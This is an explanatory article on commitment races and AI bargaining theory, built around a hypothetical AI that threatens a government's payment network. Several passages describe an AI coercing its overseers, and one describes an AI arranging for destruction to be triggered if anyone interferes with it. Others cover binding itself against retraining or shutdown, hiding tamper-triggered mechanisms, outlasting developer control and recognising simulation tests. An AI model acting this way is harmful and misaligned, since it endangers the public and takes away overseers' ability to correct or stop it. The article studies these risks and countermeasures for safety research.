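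The AI would do better to bind itself with something simple and separate from its own mind, such as a short program that erases the network's keys unless it receives the government's signature. Competent engineers can read such a program in an afternoon. But the AI has to show them where it is and how it works, and they may find a way to disable it. Hiding the program protects it, but then the AI can't prove that it has bound itself. This trade-off is less severe if the mechanism is spread over many machines, or if tampering sets it off, though officials then have more to check and may need longer to be convinced.

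Reputation can also make a commitment believable. In the security settings Conitzer considers, attackers watch a guard's patrols for weeks before they act, so they learn the guard's policy without any formal proof. An AI could build a similar reputation by making many small threats and carrying them out whenever its demands were refused. This would take time and warn the government of what is coming, and an AI that starts with a large demand would have no such record.

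The company that developed the AI may also be able to undo the commitment. If it still controls the computers the AI runs on, it can restore an earlier version, retrain the system or switch it off. The AI's commitment is then no firmer than the house buyer's bet, which the third person could cancel. A government with legal authority over the company could order it to undo the commitment, and an AI that expected this would gain little by altering its code.

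That protection has limits. Switching off the AI doesn't stop a separate program it has already started, and may remove the only party able to stop it. Developers also can't retrain copies that run on machines they don't control. An AI that has been retrained before may also arrange for the shutdown to begin as soon as anyone interferes with it. How far self-modification binds an AI therefore depends mostly on who controls the hardware and whether the threatened damage can happen without the AI.

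### Deadlines that are too short to meet

A threat can't change a government's decision if the deadline passes before anyone who could comply has read it. Suppose a fast AI tries to leave the government no time to resist by announcing that it will destroy the payment network in one minute unless the government signs over the power stations. Nobody with authority to sign will read the message in time, so the AI will destroy the network without gaining the power stations.

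In chicken, suppose A throws out the steering wheel, and B can still turn in time with probability q and always does so if able. A's average payoff is then 4q. Without committing, A averages about 2.67 in the symmetric equilibrium, so A does better by committing only if q is above two thirds. An AI that shortens the deadline it sets lowers q, and so lowers its own average payoff, unless it gains from the crash itself.

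The shortest useful deadline depends on how quickly the government can act. If its engineers need five days to inspect the mechanism and parliament then needs three weeks to pass a bill, the government can't meet a deadline of less than 26 days. If the AI plans to extend a short deadline when the government seems to be cooperating, it has to keep the power to call off the shutdown, and the ministers can then use the talks to delay the shutdown again.

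Short deadlines work better when the target can comply by doing nothing. An AI could announce that it will close the network if anyone cuts off its power in the next ten minutes. The government's slowness then helps the AI, because a government that hasn't acted has complied. Speed is therefore more useful for preventing an action than for getting a signature. The threat still makes a difference only if someone who could have cut the power has heard it.

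An AI can also exploit responses that are fast or automatic. A night-shift engineer might hand over a password within a minute, and an automated system might approve a transfer that no minister would have signed. Some contracts treat silence as consent, so a short notice period can expire before the other party has read the notice. A government can reduce the danger by deciding in advance which requests no single official or program may grant.

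If an AI can seize the power stations in a minute, it also has no need to threaten the government and wait for an answer. After the seizure, all that is left to bargain over is whether the government will try to take them back. Speed can matter in such a seizure, but the AI gains from what it has physically taken, not from having committed first.

### Running the other player in advance

A player's choice can become known before the player makes it. For example, people can run a copy of an AI system on a described situation and see what it does. Vojtěch Kovařík, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer study this possibility in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023), where one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other before choosing.

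They find that simulation can help both players when only a lack of trust keeps them from cooperating. Suppose a ministry can run a service itself or hand it to an AI. If the ministry runs it, both get 0. If the ministry hands it over and the AI is honest, both get 2. If the AI cheats, the AI gets 3 and the ministry loses 4. Without simulation, the AI would cheat, so the ministry runs the service itself.

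Suppose the ministry can pay 0.1 to simulate the AI and learn what it will do. In one equilibrium, the ministry simulates the AI a third of the time and otherwise trusts it without checking, and the AI cheats 2.5% of the time. On average the ministry gets 1.85 and the AI gets 2. The AI can't become perfectly honest in this equilibrium, because the ministry would then stop paying for simulations and cheating would become profitable again. The same logic appears in *The Fragility of Commitment*, where a responder who is already certain has no reason to check what the first mover did.

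Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer also found games in which simulation makes the players worse off. This could happen when an AI is trying to coerce a government. If government engineers run a faithful copy of the AI and find that it always carries out the shutdown after a refusal, they have proved that the threat is credible, which the AI couldn't do itself. A government might therefore prefer not to run the simulation, a tactic that has become part of the debate over commitment races. If the copy backs down instead, the ministers can refuse safely, provided it behaved as the original would and didn't recognise the test.

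Simulation can also make the slower player the first mover in effect, because the faster player can predict the slower player's choice and respond to it before it is made. This hurts the simulated player in matching pennies but can help in chicken. A fast AI that accurately predicted a slow cabinet's choices might find that the cabinet would refuse every demand and accept the loss of the network. The AI would then have to decide whether to make the threat at all, knowing that the cabinet would refuse.

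## The commitment-races argument and its critics

An AI that does not want to learn that the cabinet is stubborn can instead commit to the shutdown first and make its prediction afterwards. In *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued that many agents have a reason to commit before predicting what others will do, and that they can end up in conflicts none of them wanted. He described his claims as vaguely stated and weakly held. A year later, he added that he considered the problem one of the most important things to be thinking about.

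### Bullies and cowards

The argument is about agents that choose their actions entirely by the expected consequences. Kokotajlo calls them consequentialists, using the word more narrowly than moral philosophers do. These agents don't care how a situation came about, so they respond to a danger someone created to exploit them as they would to bad weather.

A consequentialist agent threatens others whenever it expects them to give in without retaliating. It also gives in to a credible threat whenever refusing would be worse. Kokotajlo concludes that consequentialists are both bullies and cowards. When two of them meet, the one that commits first can largely control what the other does.

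Each agent therefore wants to commit before it learns what the other has done. Once a consequentialist knows that the other is committed, its best choice is to give in, and it will do so unless it has already committed itself. But an agent that commits early still knows little about the world, the other agent and the agreements they might reach. Both would be better off if both kept learning for longer, yet each gains by cutting its own learning short. They therefore commit prematurely, and if they do so in ignorance of each other, their commitments may also be incompatible.

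The argument relies heavily on the claim that these agents give in. Kokotajlo grants that even a consequentialist child won't hand over lunch money to a bully if this would invite more bullying. He gives several reasons to expect less of this restraint among AI systems. Their threats could be so damaging that reputation would matter less, and they might not expect to meet other powerful agents who would take advantage of weakness. Some might be hard to retaliate against. They could also bind themselves by altering their code, although that reason is weaker when the other party is a government that can't tell what the altered code will do.

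One might expect a clever AI to foresee the disaster and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit starts before the AI is that clever, so it may lock in a policy that it would have rejected after more thought.

### How strong the temptation is

The game of chicken gives a rough measure. With the payoffs used earlier, a driver gets 4 for driving on when the other swerves, 2 for swerving when the other drives on, 0 for a crash, and about 2.67 on average if neither can commit. Suppose A decides whether to throw out its steering wheel without first looking at B, and r is the probability that B has already thrown out its own.

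If A commits blindly, it crashes with probability r, the chance that B has done the same. Otherwise B sees the commitment and swerves, so A averages 4(1 − r). If A waits, it swerves when it finds that B has committed and otherwise plays B on equal terms, so it averages 2r + 2.67(1 − r). A therefore does better by committing blindly when r is below 40%.

If both drivers reason this way and estimate r correctly, each commits blindly 40% of the time. They crash in 16% of games because both committed, and in another 4% because both waited and then both drove on. Without the ability to commit, they would crash in only 11% of games. The ability to commit lowers each driver's average payoff from 2.67 to 2.4.

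A worse crash weakens the temptation to commit blindly but doesn't remove it. If a crash were worth −7 to each driver, A would still gain by committing blindly when r was below about 11%. The drivers would then crash in about 2% of games, compared with 1% if neither could commit.

The calculation assumes that a driver who waits has lost the chance to commit first. If A could instantly look at B and then commit before B acted, A would average 2r + 4(1 − r), which beats committing blindly whenever r is above zero. Blind commitment makes sense only if B might commit while A is looking, or if B can exploit the fact that A looked. A fast AI facing a cabinet that needs weeks to decide usually has time to look. In terms of clock time, the pressure to race is strongest between parties of similar speed, such as two AIs.

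### Two AIs that disagree about bullying

Kokotajlo's main example involves two AIs that only want to protect themselves. Each thinks about game theory and then modifies itself to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies it. But one counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other counts any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, their commitments force them into all-out war.

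Both solutions are standard proposals for dividing the gains from an agreement. The Nash solution is the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over having no agreement. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both sides the same fraction of the most that each could gain.

Kokotajlo gives no numbers, but the two solutions differ in ordinary cases. Suppose A and B can share 100 megawatts of electricity and get nothing if they fail to agree. A can use all 100, while B can use at most 50. Each values every megawatt it can use equally.

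The Nash solution gives each side 50, because that division has the largest product, 50 × 50 = 2,500. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A 66.7 and B 33.3, so each side gets two thirds of the most it could use.

If A has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky standard and B to the Nash standard, A asks for 66.7 megawatts and B for 50. Their demands total 116.7 megawatts, but only 100 are available. Each believes that its own demand is reasonable and that the other is a bully, so each carries out its punishment. Both would have done much better with 58 megawatts for A and 42 for B.

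If A and B had each held the other's standard, A would have asked for 50 and B for 33.3, leaving some power unclaimed. Their disagreement causes a war only because each side holds the standard that favours it. An AI that chooses its standard after learning which side it is on will tend to choose the favourable one, and an AI that chooses earlier may still do so by chance.

An AI and a government could disagree in the same way about what counts as coercion. Officials might consider it routine to switch off an AI for an inspection, but an AI that had committed itself to punishing any interference would treat the shutdown as an attack.

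### Logical time

In Kokotajlo's argument, "first" and "later" refer to logical time, the order in which agents take each other's choices into account. Writers on the subject distinguish this from clock time because each agent learns about the others at its own pace while making choices, and adapts each choice to the commitments it has learned about by then.

Suppose a parliament will pass a law in June that forbids concessions to any AI that threatens public services. In March, an AI works out from the parties' statements that the law will pass, and it drops its plan to threaten the payment network. The AI acted three months before parliament in clock time, but parliament moved first in logical time because the AI had already taken parliament's choice into account.

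Thinking fast can therefore be a disadvantage. A fast thinker learns more about its opponent and, if it is a coward in Kokotajlo's sense, adapts to what it learns. In a discussion of his post, Kokotajlo described an agent that knows almost nothing and commits to getting its way or going to war. A better-informed agent that can predict this and would rather yield than fight gives in. The ignorant agent gets its way because it committed without considering any alternative.

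Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sees this conclusion as a reason to distrust the whole argument. He doubts that highly capable agents would reason their way into letting a weaker thinker take nearly everything.

### What this means for slow institutions

If Kokotajlo is right, a slow government could have an advantage over a fast AI. A ministry that follows a simple, published rule against giving in to threats is easy to predict. An AI that chooses only by consequences would foresee the ministry's refusal and see no point in threatening it. The ministry would not have to respond quickly, or even know that the AI had considered a threat.

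This works only if the AI predicts a refusal, and a cabinet may also be predictable because it always gives in. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's post, Wei Dai, who originated the decision theory that many participants use, pointed out that governments negotiate with terrorists fairly often. An AI that learned from that record would have some reason to expect concessions. It would also have to predict what ministers will do when the network is about to fail, which may differ from what they say when there is no crisis.

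The cabinet's stubbornness also helps only if the AI considers how the cabinet will respond before committing. If the AI doesn't, the stubbornness doesn't prevent the commitment, and the network is lost. The advantage also disappears if the AI doesn't mind losing the network, or if it is powerful enough to take the power stations without bargaining. Some critics of Kokotajlo think raw power will usually matter more than the order of commitments.

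### Keeping to the policy that looked best beforehand

Kokotajlo thought the danger would be particularly great for agents that become updateless. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned what situation it was in. He compared becoming updateless to making many commitments at once.

The usual illustration is the counterfactual mugging. A man tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks you for $100. If it lands tails, he gives you $10,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid him on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average, but once the coin has landed heads, paying just costs you $100. An updateless agent still pays, because paying was part of the best policy before the toss.

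Similarly, an updateless agent can refuse to give in to a threat even when giving in would leave it better off, if a policy of refusing looked best beforehand. Its choice therefore depends heavily on what it believed beforehand. According to *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), commitment races might push early AI systems into such a policy before they are aware of some relevant possibilities. The paper proposes that agents revise their starting beliefs when they become aware of a new possibility, then reconsider the policy from those revised beliefs.

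Martín Soto was also sceptical in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024). Yudkowsky objected that updatelessness protects an agent from being harmed by what it learns, because the agent can learn that an opponent has committed and still respond as its earlier self would have wanted.

Soto agreed that such an agent can learn freely. But it must still decide in advance how far its actions should depend on what it learns. Adapting to an opponent's commitment avoids a crash but may let the opponent exploit the agent, while ignoring the commitment prevents this kind of exploitation but may lead to a crash. Which policy looks better depends on the opponents the agent expects to meet, and two updateless agents that start with different expectations may adopt policies that clash.

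Anthony DiGiovanni (2023) similarly concluded in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that updatelessness can help an agent allow for contingencies that a crude commitment would overlook, but doesn't remove the agent's incentive to keep its decision from depending on the other side's.

### Yudkowsky's randomised refusal

Yudkowsky mainly objects that capable agents would not be cowards. He thinks races arise only between agents that respond foolishly to an opponent who appears committed. He illustrates a better response with an ultimatum game over $10, in which the responder considers $5 each fair. If the other player demands $6, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6 and otherwise refuses, leaving both with nothing.

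The demander then averages slightly less than $5 (6 × 5/6) and would have done at least as well by asking for $5. The responder can treat any higher demand the same way, granting a demand of d dollars with a probability just under 5/d.

| Demand | Chance of getting it | Demander's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $6 | just under 83% | just under $5.00 | about $3.33 |
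| $8 | just under 63% | just under $5.00 | about $1.25 |
| $9 | just under 56% | just under $5.00 | about $0.56 |

Against a demand of $6, the responder averages about $3.33 under this policy, less than the $4 it could have accepted for certain. The policy is worthwhile if it discourages enough unfair demands, and it can discourage a demander only if the demander knows the policy and cares about its own average payoff.

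The policy is also mild. *Probabilistic Negotiation* explains that in Yudkowsky's solution, the responder doesn't try to destroy everything the demander hoped to gain, because the unfair offer might be an honest mistake. This would help the two AIs that share the 100 megawatts. If A demands 66.7 and B thinks A should get 50, B grants the demand almost three quarters of the time, so they end up with nothing in about a quarter of cases instead of always going to war.

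Suppose B, a driver in a game of chicken, thinks both drivers should swerve and get 3 each. If B drives on slightly more than a quarter of the time when the other driver has committed to driving straight, that driver averages just under 3 and gains nothing by committing. B averages about 1.5 against such a driver, compared with 2 if it always swerved.

People already do something a little like this. *Ultimatum Game* summarises experiments in which responders almost always accepted $5 out of $10 and were more likely to reject lower offers the further they fell below $5. But a cabinet would find it hard to follow Yudkowsky's rule deliberately. Ministers would have to let a lottery decide whether the country loses its payment network, and then respect the result. If the AI expects them to ignore the lottery and sign, the rule doesn't deter it.

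### Would capable AIs agree on what is fair?

Kokotajlo accepted most of Yudkowsky's reasoning. An agent that turns down $4 when the alternative is nothing isn't a consequentialist in Kokotajlo's sense, so his argument was not about such agents. He thinks truly rational agents will probably handle these situations well. He worries that developers may build less sensible agents, because under the standard theories of rational choice an agent should make the best response to whatever its opponent does. An AI might also learn to respond this way early in its training and get caught in a race before it can improve its reasoning.

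He later gave reasons for optimism. An agent that understands the problem has a reason to stop being a pure consequentialist, and neither animals nor AI systems start out as one unless someone designs them that way. A bully also gains less when more agents have defences against exploitation. The same is true in the chicken calculation, where a driver that always refuses to swerve is as dangerous to A as one that has committed to a demand, so A does better to wait if such drivers make up more than 40% of the population.

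Wei Dai was less confident that a good solution exists even in theory. He had worked on the problem on and off since 2009 without much progress, and thought that others had become stuck at about the same point. Yudkowsky had shown what he would do in one game, but nobody knew how to turn this into a general method for making decisions. Wei Dai thought it equally plausible that agents would just try to win the races as cleverly as they could, with some trading and cooperation. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't know how to resolve the underlying problem either, and that he had been describing properties a solution should have.

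The two also differed over how well AI systems would cope by default. Kokotajlo compared the situation to kidnapping. Most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, yet kidnapping is uncommon in most countries because governments suppress it. He expected AIs to create and enforce norms at least as well as people do. Wei Dai answered that AIs that learn from or defer to people may be no better than people at handling threats. He also thought exploitation could become much worse, because human exploiters have to keep their victims alive and fairly content, whereas a future exploiter could demand that its victims build an AI loyal to it and let that AI take over.

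DiGiovanni questioned whether Yudkowsky's refusal would work against the opponents that matter. Refusal deters opponents that adjust their demands to the responder's policy. But an opponent that expects compromise to weaken its bargaining position may already have committed never to accept a fair split, so the responder's policy can't influence it. Such an opponent isn't necessarily stupid, since the commitment may have looked profitable at the time.

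Soto argued that an opponent could also use the method against the responder, by finding out what the responder considers fair and punishing it for holding that standard. Suppose the opponent considers $6 its own fair share. It commits to demand $6 from anyone who accepts that standard and $9 from anyone who insists on $5 each. A responder that insists on $5 then averages about $0.56, by the table above, but would get $4 by adopting the opponent's standard. The punishment costs the opponent almost nothing, because under Yudkowsky's rule it averages nearly $5 whether it demands $6 or $9. The responder could make the punishment expensive by refusing large demands more often, but then both would more often get nothing.

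Yudkowsky denied that superintelligent agents would compete to reason one level further than their opponents. He expected them to find a way to bargain that gives neither side a reason to try this, and to refuse to give in to an opponent who tried anyway. Soto considered this attitude itself a standard of fairness, and asked why most superintelligent agents would share it. An AI that believes others are simulating it and adapting to the results has a reason to be as stubborn as possible.

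Soto also does not think that greater intelligence will necessarily solve the problem. Some tasks, such as beating a human at the board game Go, have a fixed difficulty, so a sufficiently capable AI will succeed at them. Beating a copy of itself at Go gets no easier as the AI improves, because its opponent improves too. Soto thinks avoiding damaging conflict is like playing against a copy, because more capable agents can find better ways to cooperate but also better ways to get a little more than their share.

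None of these critics claims that disaster is likely. DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases and objects mainly to how confidently others predict this. He also doesn't expect extreme demands to be the norm, because a wider range of agents will accept a fair demand than an extreme one. The disagreement is about whether capable AIs will reliably choose compatible standards of fairness without any preparation by their developers.

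### Why a bargainer might refuse to look

In *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), DiGiovanni describes the problem using two AIs, Alice and Bob, who each choose a program to bargain for them. A program can take the other program into account, so the agents have options besides making a rigid demand or surrendering. For example, Alice's program might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would eventually accept, and otherwise insist on at least half.

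The model has two phases. In the first, the agents can commit to limits on the program that will bargain for them, learn or avoid learning what the other has committed to, and think or develop new abilities. An agent can make a partial commitment, for instance by promising never to accept less than half and leaving the rest open. The first phase ends once each agent knows which program the other has chosen. In the second, the programs bargain, and if their demands are incompatible, each carries out the response it announced for that case, such as walking away or fighting.

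Suppose a trusted server stores Alice's program and Bob can read it before he chooses his own. By reading it, he could make sure their demands are compatible. But Alice can anticipate that if Bob reads her program, he is probably planning to adapt to it, so she can safely ask for more. She therefore adds a clause that raises her demand if Bob has read the program.

Suppose $10 is at stake and the clause raises Alice's demand to $8. If Bob looks, he gets $2 for certain. If he demands $5 without looking, he gets $5, or nothing if the two demands clash. As long as the chance of a clash is below 60%, he does better on average by not looking. Blind commitment can therefore be attractive even if Bob has plenty of time and could read the program instantly.

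In the payment network example, this gives an AI a reason to commit blindly even though it has weeks to study the government, but only if it believes that ministers could tell whether it had studied them and would be tougher if it had. Ministers would find it hard to tell, and they would have to decide quickly how to respond. The AI would probably assume that they expected it to study them anyway. DiGiovanni's model fits two AIs that can inspect each other's programs far better than an AI and a cabinet. It also leaves out reputation, bluffing and the choices of the AIs' developers.

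### Blindfolds

A commitment works only if the other side learns of it, so one commenter on Kokotajlo's post objected that a driver in a game of chicken can put on a blindfold. The other driver then gains nothing by throwing out the steering wheel, and if both wear blindfolds, neither has a reason to throw theirs out. A driver could also add a laser scanner that beeps only when the other car has swerved. The drivers would then be back in the original game, with both still able to steer.

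For a blindfold to work, the other driver has to see it before committing. If A has already thrown out its wheel when B covers its eyes, A can't respond, and B no longer knows that it needs to swerve. Kokotajlo added that wearing a blindfold is a kind of commitment, because the driver has decided to act on what it already believes, hoping the other will adapt. The drivers may still crash if each wrongly expects the other to be watching. In his view, blindfolds and scanners add moves to the race but don't end it.

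DiGiovanni describes a situation in which an AI might temporarily block incoming information. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated bargaining policy but can't yet prove that she is bound to it. Meanwhile, Bob could commit to a high demand, which he would do only if he expected it to influence her. Alice can remove his reason to commit by blocking news of his demand until she is ready and showing him that she has done so. But Bob may be doing the same, in which case neither knows what the other has demanded.

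As a related precaution, Kokotajlo suggested that an AI could postpone thinking in detail about what hostile agents might commit to until it has found a good way to bargain. It would keep learning about other things, so it would not have to choose between committing in ignorance and learning something others could exploit.

Governments can't easily avoid learning of an AI's threat. The AI could publish it, and ministers would read about it in the news even if they had ordered their staff not to open the AI's messages. An official who sees that the payment network is about to fail will also want to know why. A government can more easily make a threat ineffective by taking away the recipient's power to comply. This works only if the AI knows about the arrangement in advance.

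### Demands that adjust to the other side

If blind commitments are dangerous, an obvious alternative is a conditional commitment, in which one party's action depends on what the other does. Bob's program might demand $6 of the $10 but lower its demand to $4 if $6 would clash with Alice's demand. This seems to protect him from committing prematurely, because he doesn't have to know her demand in advance.

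Alice can exploit this too. She would normally demand $5, but she adds a clause that demands $6 from any program that backs down after a clash. Bob's flexible program then gets $4. If he had rigidly demanded $5, her clause would not have applied and he would have got $5. Bob may therefore prefer a program that never backs down, especially if he thinks a clash is unlikely. DiGiovanni notes that both sides can reason this way. One agent may think, "They will refuse high demands, so I should ask for less," while the other makes a high demand first and expects its opponent to show the same restraint.

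Kokotajlo also argued that an agent that promises to retaliate "unless" certain conditions apply may need a long time to think of all the reasonable conditions to include. In the process, it may realise that some opponents will threaten it no matter what it commits to. If it is a coward, it will make an exception for them, and they will get what they want.

Some exceptions help without inviting exploitation. An agent might promise to reconsider if it discovers that it misunderstood a request, but not merely because the other side has threatened it. It would then have to distinguish genuine explanations from threats disguised as explanations. People find this difficult too, and a more capable opponent would look for cases the agent misclassifies.

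Alice and Bob might instead rely on similar reasoning. If each believed that the other thought exactly as it did, each could conclude that if it made a fair demand, the other would too. Besides sharing a theory of rational choice, they would have to describe the situation in the same way, notice the same evidence and start with similar beliefs about each other. DiGiovanni sees no strong reason to expect all this of AIs trained by different developers. He would therefore leave the choice of bargaining strategy to more capable AIs and concentrate on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes in how the parties bargain that leave each at least as well off whatever it demands.

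### When neither side knows what to expect

Game theorists usually predict that players will reach a Nash equilibrium, but DiGiovanni doesn't assume this for AI bargaining. An agent needs accurate expectations about its opponent to choose the best response, and it may have decided not to learn about the opponent because doing so would weaken its own bargaining position.

Past behaviour is an uncertain guide to how an opponent will bargain. The opponent's earlier disputes may have had much lower stakes, or taken place where a court could enforce the result, and the opponent may have learned from them since. Introspection helps only if the opponent thinks in a similar way. Even two careful agents can therefore reach different conclusions about how the other will bargain.

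In the chicken calculation, drivers who knew the true value of r committed blindly 40% of the time and crashed in one game in five. If each instead believes there is only a 10% chance that the other has committed, committing blindly seems to be worth 3.6 and waiting only 2.6, so both commit and crash every time. If each put the chance at 50%, both would wait, and they would crash in only one game in nine.

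An AI and a government would face the same uncertainty. A government facing the first serious threat from an AI would have no earlier cases to help it judge whether AIs carry out their threats. The AI would have a long record of how governments have treated human blackmailers, but no record of how they treat an AI that makes threats.

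## Ways to keep incompatible commitments from ending in conflict

Two parties that can't predict each other may still be able to limit the damage when their commitments conflict. In the game of chicken, the simplest way is to let a driver who has thrown out the steering wheel get it back.

### A delay before commitments bind

*Boomerang*, a protocol posted online by July 2023, requires everyone to register their commitments in one place. The registry could be an international body or a blockchain, which is a shared public record that no single party controls. The registry records when each commitment is made, and its maker then has a fixed period in which to withdraw it.

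In one example, Alice and Bob play a game of chicken in which commitments stay tentative for one minute. Each driver loses 100 in a crash. A driver who swerves loses 20, and one who drives on while the other swerves gains 10. Alice commits to driving on after one second. Bob hasn't seen this yet and makes the same commitment a second later. If their commitments were binding immediately, they would crash.

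Before the minute is up, each driver sends the registry a final decision in scrambled form, which nobody else can read but everyone can check once the driver reveals the original. Alice decides to keep her commitment. Bob's commitment becomes final one second after hers, so the rules let him make his decision depend on hers, and he decides to withdraw his commitment if she keeps hers. When they reveal their decisions, Alice drives on and Bob swerves.

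Bob has little reason to be more stubborn. If Alice keeps her commitment, he loses 20 instead of 100, and if she withdraws, he can still drive on. Stubbornness would help him only if Alice learned of it in time to back down. To keep final decisions secret until they bind, the rules allow anyone who knows a decision early to cancel the commitment.

A further rule lets the drivers improve on their hasty choices. Bob might offer to stop, admit publicly that Alice is the braver driver and pay her 1 if she also stops. She would get 11 instead of 10, and he would lose 1 instead of 20. Alice must decide before Bob does, so she needs a guarantee that he won't drive on after she backs down. The rule therefore lets Bob allow her decision to depend on his later one.

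The delay also creates new races. A driver who submits a final decision right away hints that she won't withdraw, so both drivers would hurry to submit. The proposed fix is to accept no final decisions until part of the period has passed. Near the deadline, Alice might keep rejecting Bob's offers in the hope of a better one until he has no time to make another. Under the proposal, new offers would end some time before the deadline and Alice would have to wait briefly before rejecting one, so that both would know which offer was the last.

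The author accepts that parties would still race to register first. An AI that drafts its demands in seconds would nearly always register before a government, so the government would have to give way. The government would be first only if it had registered its commitment before the dispute began.

The delay protects people only if it gives them enough time. One minute may be enough for two programs, but a cabinet couldn't meet that quickly. The government that needed 26 days to inspect the shutdown mechanism and pass a bill would need a delay of at least 26 days. A delay that long would also hold up useful commitments, such as a guarantee of bank deposits during a panic.

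Parliaments would also have trouble following the secrecy rule. The author admits that a party could get around it by announcing its decision and paying a reliable agent to scramble and submit it. Nobody else would know the random characters in the scrambled version, so nobody could use the rule to cancel the commitment. A parliament that voted in public and left the submission to a clerk would do the same unintentionally.

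A commenter objected that whoever commits first would rather make an irrevocable commitment outside the registry. The author replied that Alice loses nothing by registering, since her commitment becomes final before Bob's, but agreed that the protocol fails if committing elsewhere is easy. Participants might have to penalise outside commitments, which would take an enormous amount of cooperation. An AI that already controls the payment network could set up the shutdown without registering anything.

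### The same demands with a less harmful clash

Parties can also agree in advance on what happens if their demands turn out to be incompatible. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes two imaginary countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert with oil under it. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission whose judgement it trusts more than its own. Each commission can either demand the desert by sending an army or only defend its country's existing borders.

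| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland demands** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland refrains** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both countries demand the desert, they fight a devastating war. Suppose each parliament instead tells its commission to raise no army and to make any demand by sending only the country's leader. If both leaders claim the desert, they don't start a war, and the outcome is worth 1 to each country. But each parliament also tells its commission to treat that outcome as if it were worth −3.

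The commissions face the same payoff table as before, so they should demand the desert exactly as often. If both demand it at the same time, each country now gets 1 instead of −3. All other payoffs stay the same.

In the symmetric equilibrium of the original game, each commission demands the desert one time in four. War then breaks out one time in 16, and each country averages 0.75. Under the new instructions, each averages 1. The gain would be much larger if both commissions were certain to demand the desert, and zero if they never clashed. Neither country can lose from the change, so the parliaments don't need to know how likely a clash is.

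Oesterheld and Conitzer call a change to the game a "safe" Pareto improvement if it is certain to leave every original player at least as well off as under the default instructions to their representatives. They assume that a representative never chooses an option if another would be better whatever the other representative does. They also assume that representatives play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels and the scale of their payoffs.

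The parliaments must also be able to bind their commissions publicly, and each instruction must apply only if the other parliament gives a matching instruction. Otherwise, one country could raise an army against an unarmed neighbour, gaining 5 while the neighbour lost 5.

A slow institution could take part in such an arrangement, because it can do its work before the dispute and leave the quick decisions to a representative. Checking the other side's instructions would be harder. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study promises that observers can check afterwards from the players' actions. One kind is disarmament, a promise not to use certain options. Inspectors can look for an army without reading anyone's code. They could also remove an AI's known means of shutting down the payment network, though they might miss others.

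A regulator might have a different role, choosing the game that others will play. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) considers an outsider who makes this choice and can't tell which equilibrium the players will reach. A government that wrote the rules for negotiations between companies' AI systems would be in a similar position.

### Why the target has to yield as before

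The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, describes two other forms of safe Pareto improvement in its April 2026 agenda. One is simulated conflict, in which the parties bargain as they otherwise would, but accept the result of a simulated war if they fail to agree. The agenda mentions single combat between champions as a possible historical precedent.

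An AI's designers might give it a surrogate goal, which is a strong dislike of something harmless, such as the deletion of a worthless file. A blackmailer who would have threatened the AI's data centre could then threaten the file instead, which would be easier to carry out. If the AI refused and he carried out the threat, only the file would be lost. The blackmailer has a reason to switch only if the AI gives in to the new threat as readily as it would have to the old one.

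A cabinet could hardly meet that condition. Ministers wouldn't hand over the power stations to save a worthless file, even if parliament had declared it precious. The same problem affects a milder agreement, under which the AI would respond to a refusal by shutting down the country's payment network for a day instead of permanently. This would leave the AI's position unchanged only if ministers yielded as often as they would have under the original threat. They would probably refuse if they risked losing the network for only a day, and an AI that foresaw this would not accept the agreement.

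### Programs that renegotiate

Two AIs that can read each other's programs could build the agreement into those programs. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) calls these renegotiation programs. Each contains an ordinary bargaining program, its default. When two renegotiation programs meet, each works out what the two defaults would do against each other. If the result would be wasteful, each proposes an outcome that is at least as good for both, and they carry it out if their proposals match. Otherwise, each does what its default would have done.

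In one of the paper's examples, two AI assistants arrange a meeting between their principals. The first slot is worth 3 to one principal and 1 to the other, the second slot reverses those values, and the third is worth 1 to each. Each assistant's default program insists on its own principal's favourite slot, so the principals never meet and both get 0. If both assistants use renegotiation programs that propose the third slot after a clash, each principal gets 1.

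In the bargain over $10, Bob's flexible program lowered its demand after a clash, which gave Alice a reason to demand more. A renegotiation program avoids this problem because it can keep demanding $6 and change only what happens after a clash.

Suppose Alice and Bob make incompatible demands of $5 and $6, and a fight would cost each of them $5. If both of their programs propose walking away instead, each person gets nothing but avoids the loss. Alice might consider demanding $8 from programs that renegotiate. Bob's program would still demand $6, and it can walk away only from opponents who treat it no worse than they would treat the same program without renegotiation. Alice's higher demand would then lead to a fight and gain her nothing.

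### Disagreeing about the alternative

The two sides may still disagree about which outcome should replace the fight, which brings back the original bargaining problem. DiGiovanni and his co-authors therefore let each program announce a set of outcomes it would accept, and this set can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, the programs choose an outcome from the overlap that neither side can improve on without hurting the other.

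Under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that this can guarantee each player at least the worst payoff it could get in any efficient outcome, meaning one where neither player can do better without hurting the other. Each player also expects to do at least as well using a program that offers this guarantee as using one that doesn't. In chicken with the payoffs used earlier, the guaranteed payoff is 2, which a driver gets by swerving while the other drives on. Two drivers who would have crashed and got 0 would each get at least 2, provided there is an outcome that gives both of them that much, for example if both can stop.

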